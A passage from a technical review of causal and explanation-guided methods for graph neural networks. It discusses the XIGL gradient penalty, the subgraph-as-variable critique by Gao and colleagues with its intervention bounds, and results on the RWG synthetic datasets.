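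The score measures prediction across the chosen splits, so it cannot support a causal claim alone. In the motif-and-base example with the added side chain, an explanation that guided a new network from the base to the motif would raise test accuracy from 10% to 85%, an EGS of 750%. One that guided it to the side chain would still score 700% and so look almost as successful. The gradient penalty could also reduce overfitting regardless of which nodes it protects, so the test needs a random explanation of the same size as a control.

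Younesian and colleagues use a similar penalty to correct a network with marks from an expert. If $e_j$ is 1 for a node the expert considers relevant and 0 otherwise, and $s_j$ is the network's gradient at node $j$, their method, XIGL, adds

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_j (1 - e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

to the classification loss. Suppose one shortcut node has a gradient of 3 and four motif nodes have gradients of 1. The fraction is then 9/13 = 0.69, and training lowers it by shifting sensitivity to the motif. Dividing by the total prevents the network from satisfying the penalty by reducing all gradients to zero.

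Unlike pooled data, the marks give a reason to prefer one predictive part over another. With marks on every training graph, the GIN's accuracy on the digits with coloured corners rose from 0.20% to 33.38%, the GCN's rose by about 4 points, and GraphSAGE's fell by less than a point. On the graphs with a giveaway node, all four networks improved to between 70.53% and 74.27%, but the standard deviations were 18 to 21 points over five runs, so some runs probably still relied on the shortcut.

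Marking every graph takes a lot of work, so XIGL can also choose which ones to show the expert. Choosing graphs whose gradients concentrate on a few nodes worked best overall, but for the GIN, choosing at random worked better on both datasets. In all these experiments, the marks came from the known ground truth. Real experts may mark the wrong nodes, though Younesian and colleagues point out that recognising an obvious shortcut is easier than knowing the true cause.

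### Treating a subgraph as one causal variable

All the tests so far rely on "the causal subgraph" being a meaningful variable. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) question this in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference in Graph Representation*. They argue that because a subgraph merges many nodes and edges into one variable, it can violate two assumptions of causal inference. The Markov assumption is that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, once its direct causes are known. The faithfulness assumption (unrelated to faithful explanations) is that the only independences in the data are those that follow from the Markov assumption.

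The problem arises when two merged variables each contain causes of the other. Suppose a molecule's ring determines which functional group a chemist can attach, and the functional group determines which protecting group the chemist adds elsewhere. If only the functional group affects the label, it is $G_c$, and the ring and the protecting group together form $G_s$. $G_s$ then contains both a cause of $G_c$ (the ring) and an effect of it (the protecting group). A single arrow between $G_s$ and $G_c$ omits one of these relations, while two arrows form a loop, which structural causal models exclude. None of the three diagrams used for splitting methods fits this case.

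Gao and colleagues call the violation inevitable in their introduction, but they prove it only for certain cases. Their argument about faithfulness is also weak, because it relies on two independent pieces inside one merged variable, while faithfulness concerns relations between the variables that remain after merging.

Their alternative is to treat every indivisible element of a graph as its own variable, which has a price. To establish all the causal relations by changing one element at a time, a researcher needs at least

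$$\min\left\lceil\frac{n - r}{2}\right\rceil$$

interventions, where $n$ is the number of distinct elements and labels, and $r$ the number of maximal cliques, groups in which every pair has a direct causal link and which no further element can join. The minimum runs over all diagrams that observed data cannot tell apart. If each intervention changes $k$ elements at once, the bound is of the order of $(n/k)\log\log k$. For the Citeseer citation network, Gao and colleagues put the requirement at several thousand.

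The bound depends heavily on the causal structure. If 3,000 elements all link directly to one another, they form one clique and the bound is 1,500. If they form a simple chain, there are 2,999 cliques and the bound is one. The bound applies to finding the whole causal diagram, a much larger task than predicting a label.

A defender of splitting methods can therefore reply that a coarse variable may be good enough for prediction. Gao and colleagues provide support for this themselves, by proving that merging does no harm to a model of the label under two conditions:

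- A merged variable that directly causes the label must not contain both a cause and an effect of some other element.
- Direct causes of the label must not share a merged variable with anything else.

The molecule with the protecting group meets both conditions, even though no valid diagram connects its two merged parts. Replacing the ring and the protecting group does not change the label, because only the functional group affects it. But checking the conditions requires knowing the direct causes of the label, which is what the mask is supposed to find. A mask that includes a piece of the base breaks the second condition.

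To test the theory, Gao and colleagues built RWG, a family of synthetic datasets with known causes. Its molecular version combines 26 chemical motifs, such as a benzene ring, using 15 kinds of connector. Its citation version uses 25 rules for how papers cite each other and 24 ways of generating node features. A chosen element determines the label, and another element correlates with the label only in training. In places, the molecular version only loosely resembles chemistry. For example, anthracene is listed with 24 nodes and 12 edges, but connecting 24 nodes takes at least 23 edges.

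Gao and colleagues used the true division to hold the spurious part constant, and accuracy returned almost to its level without spurious correlations. This supports the reply about coarse variables. As they moved more of the spurious part into the part treated as causal, accuracy fell, and it varied more on RWG than on the simpler motif graphs of Wu and colleagues. Even with training on purely causal graphs, accuracy dropped sharply once the test graphs contained 70% extraneous material.

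DIR has to find the division by itself. On the molecular version of RWG, it scored 49.00% with a standard deviation of 5.26 points, while a plain GIN scored 50.50% with a standard deviation of 8.44. These spreads are too wide to show that either is better. DIR clearly beat the GIN, by 63.00% to 36.50%, when the same chemical motifs appeared in the simpler motif graphs, so realistic motifs alone do not explain why it failed to beat the GIN on RWG.
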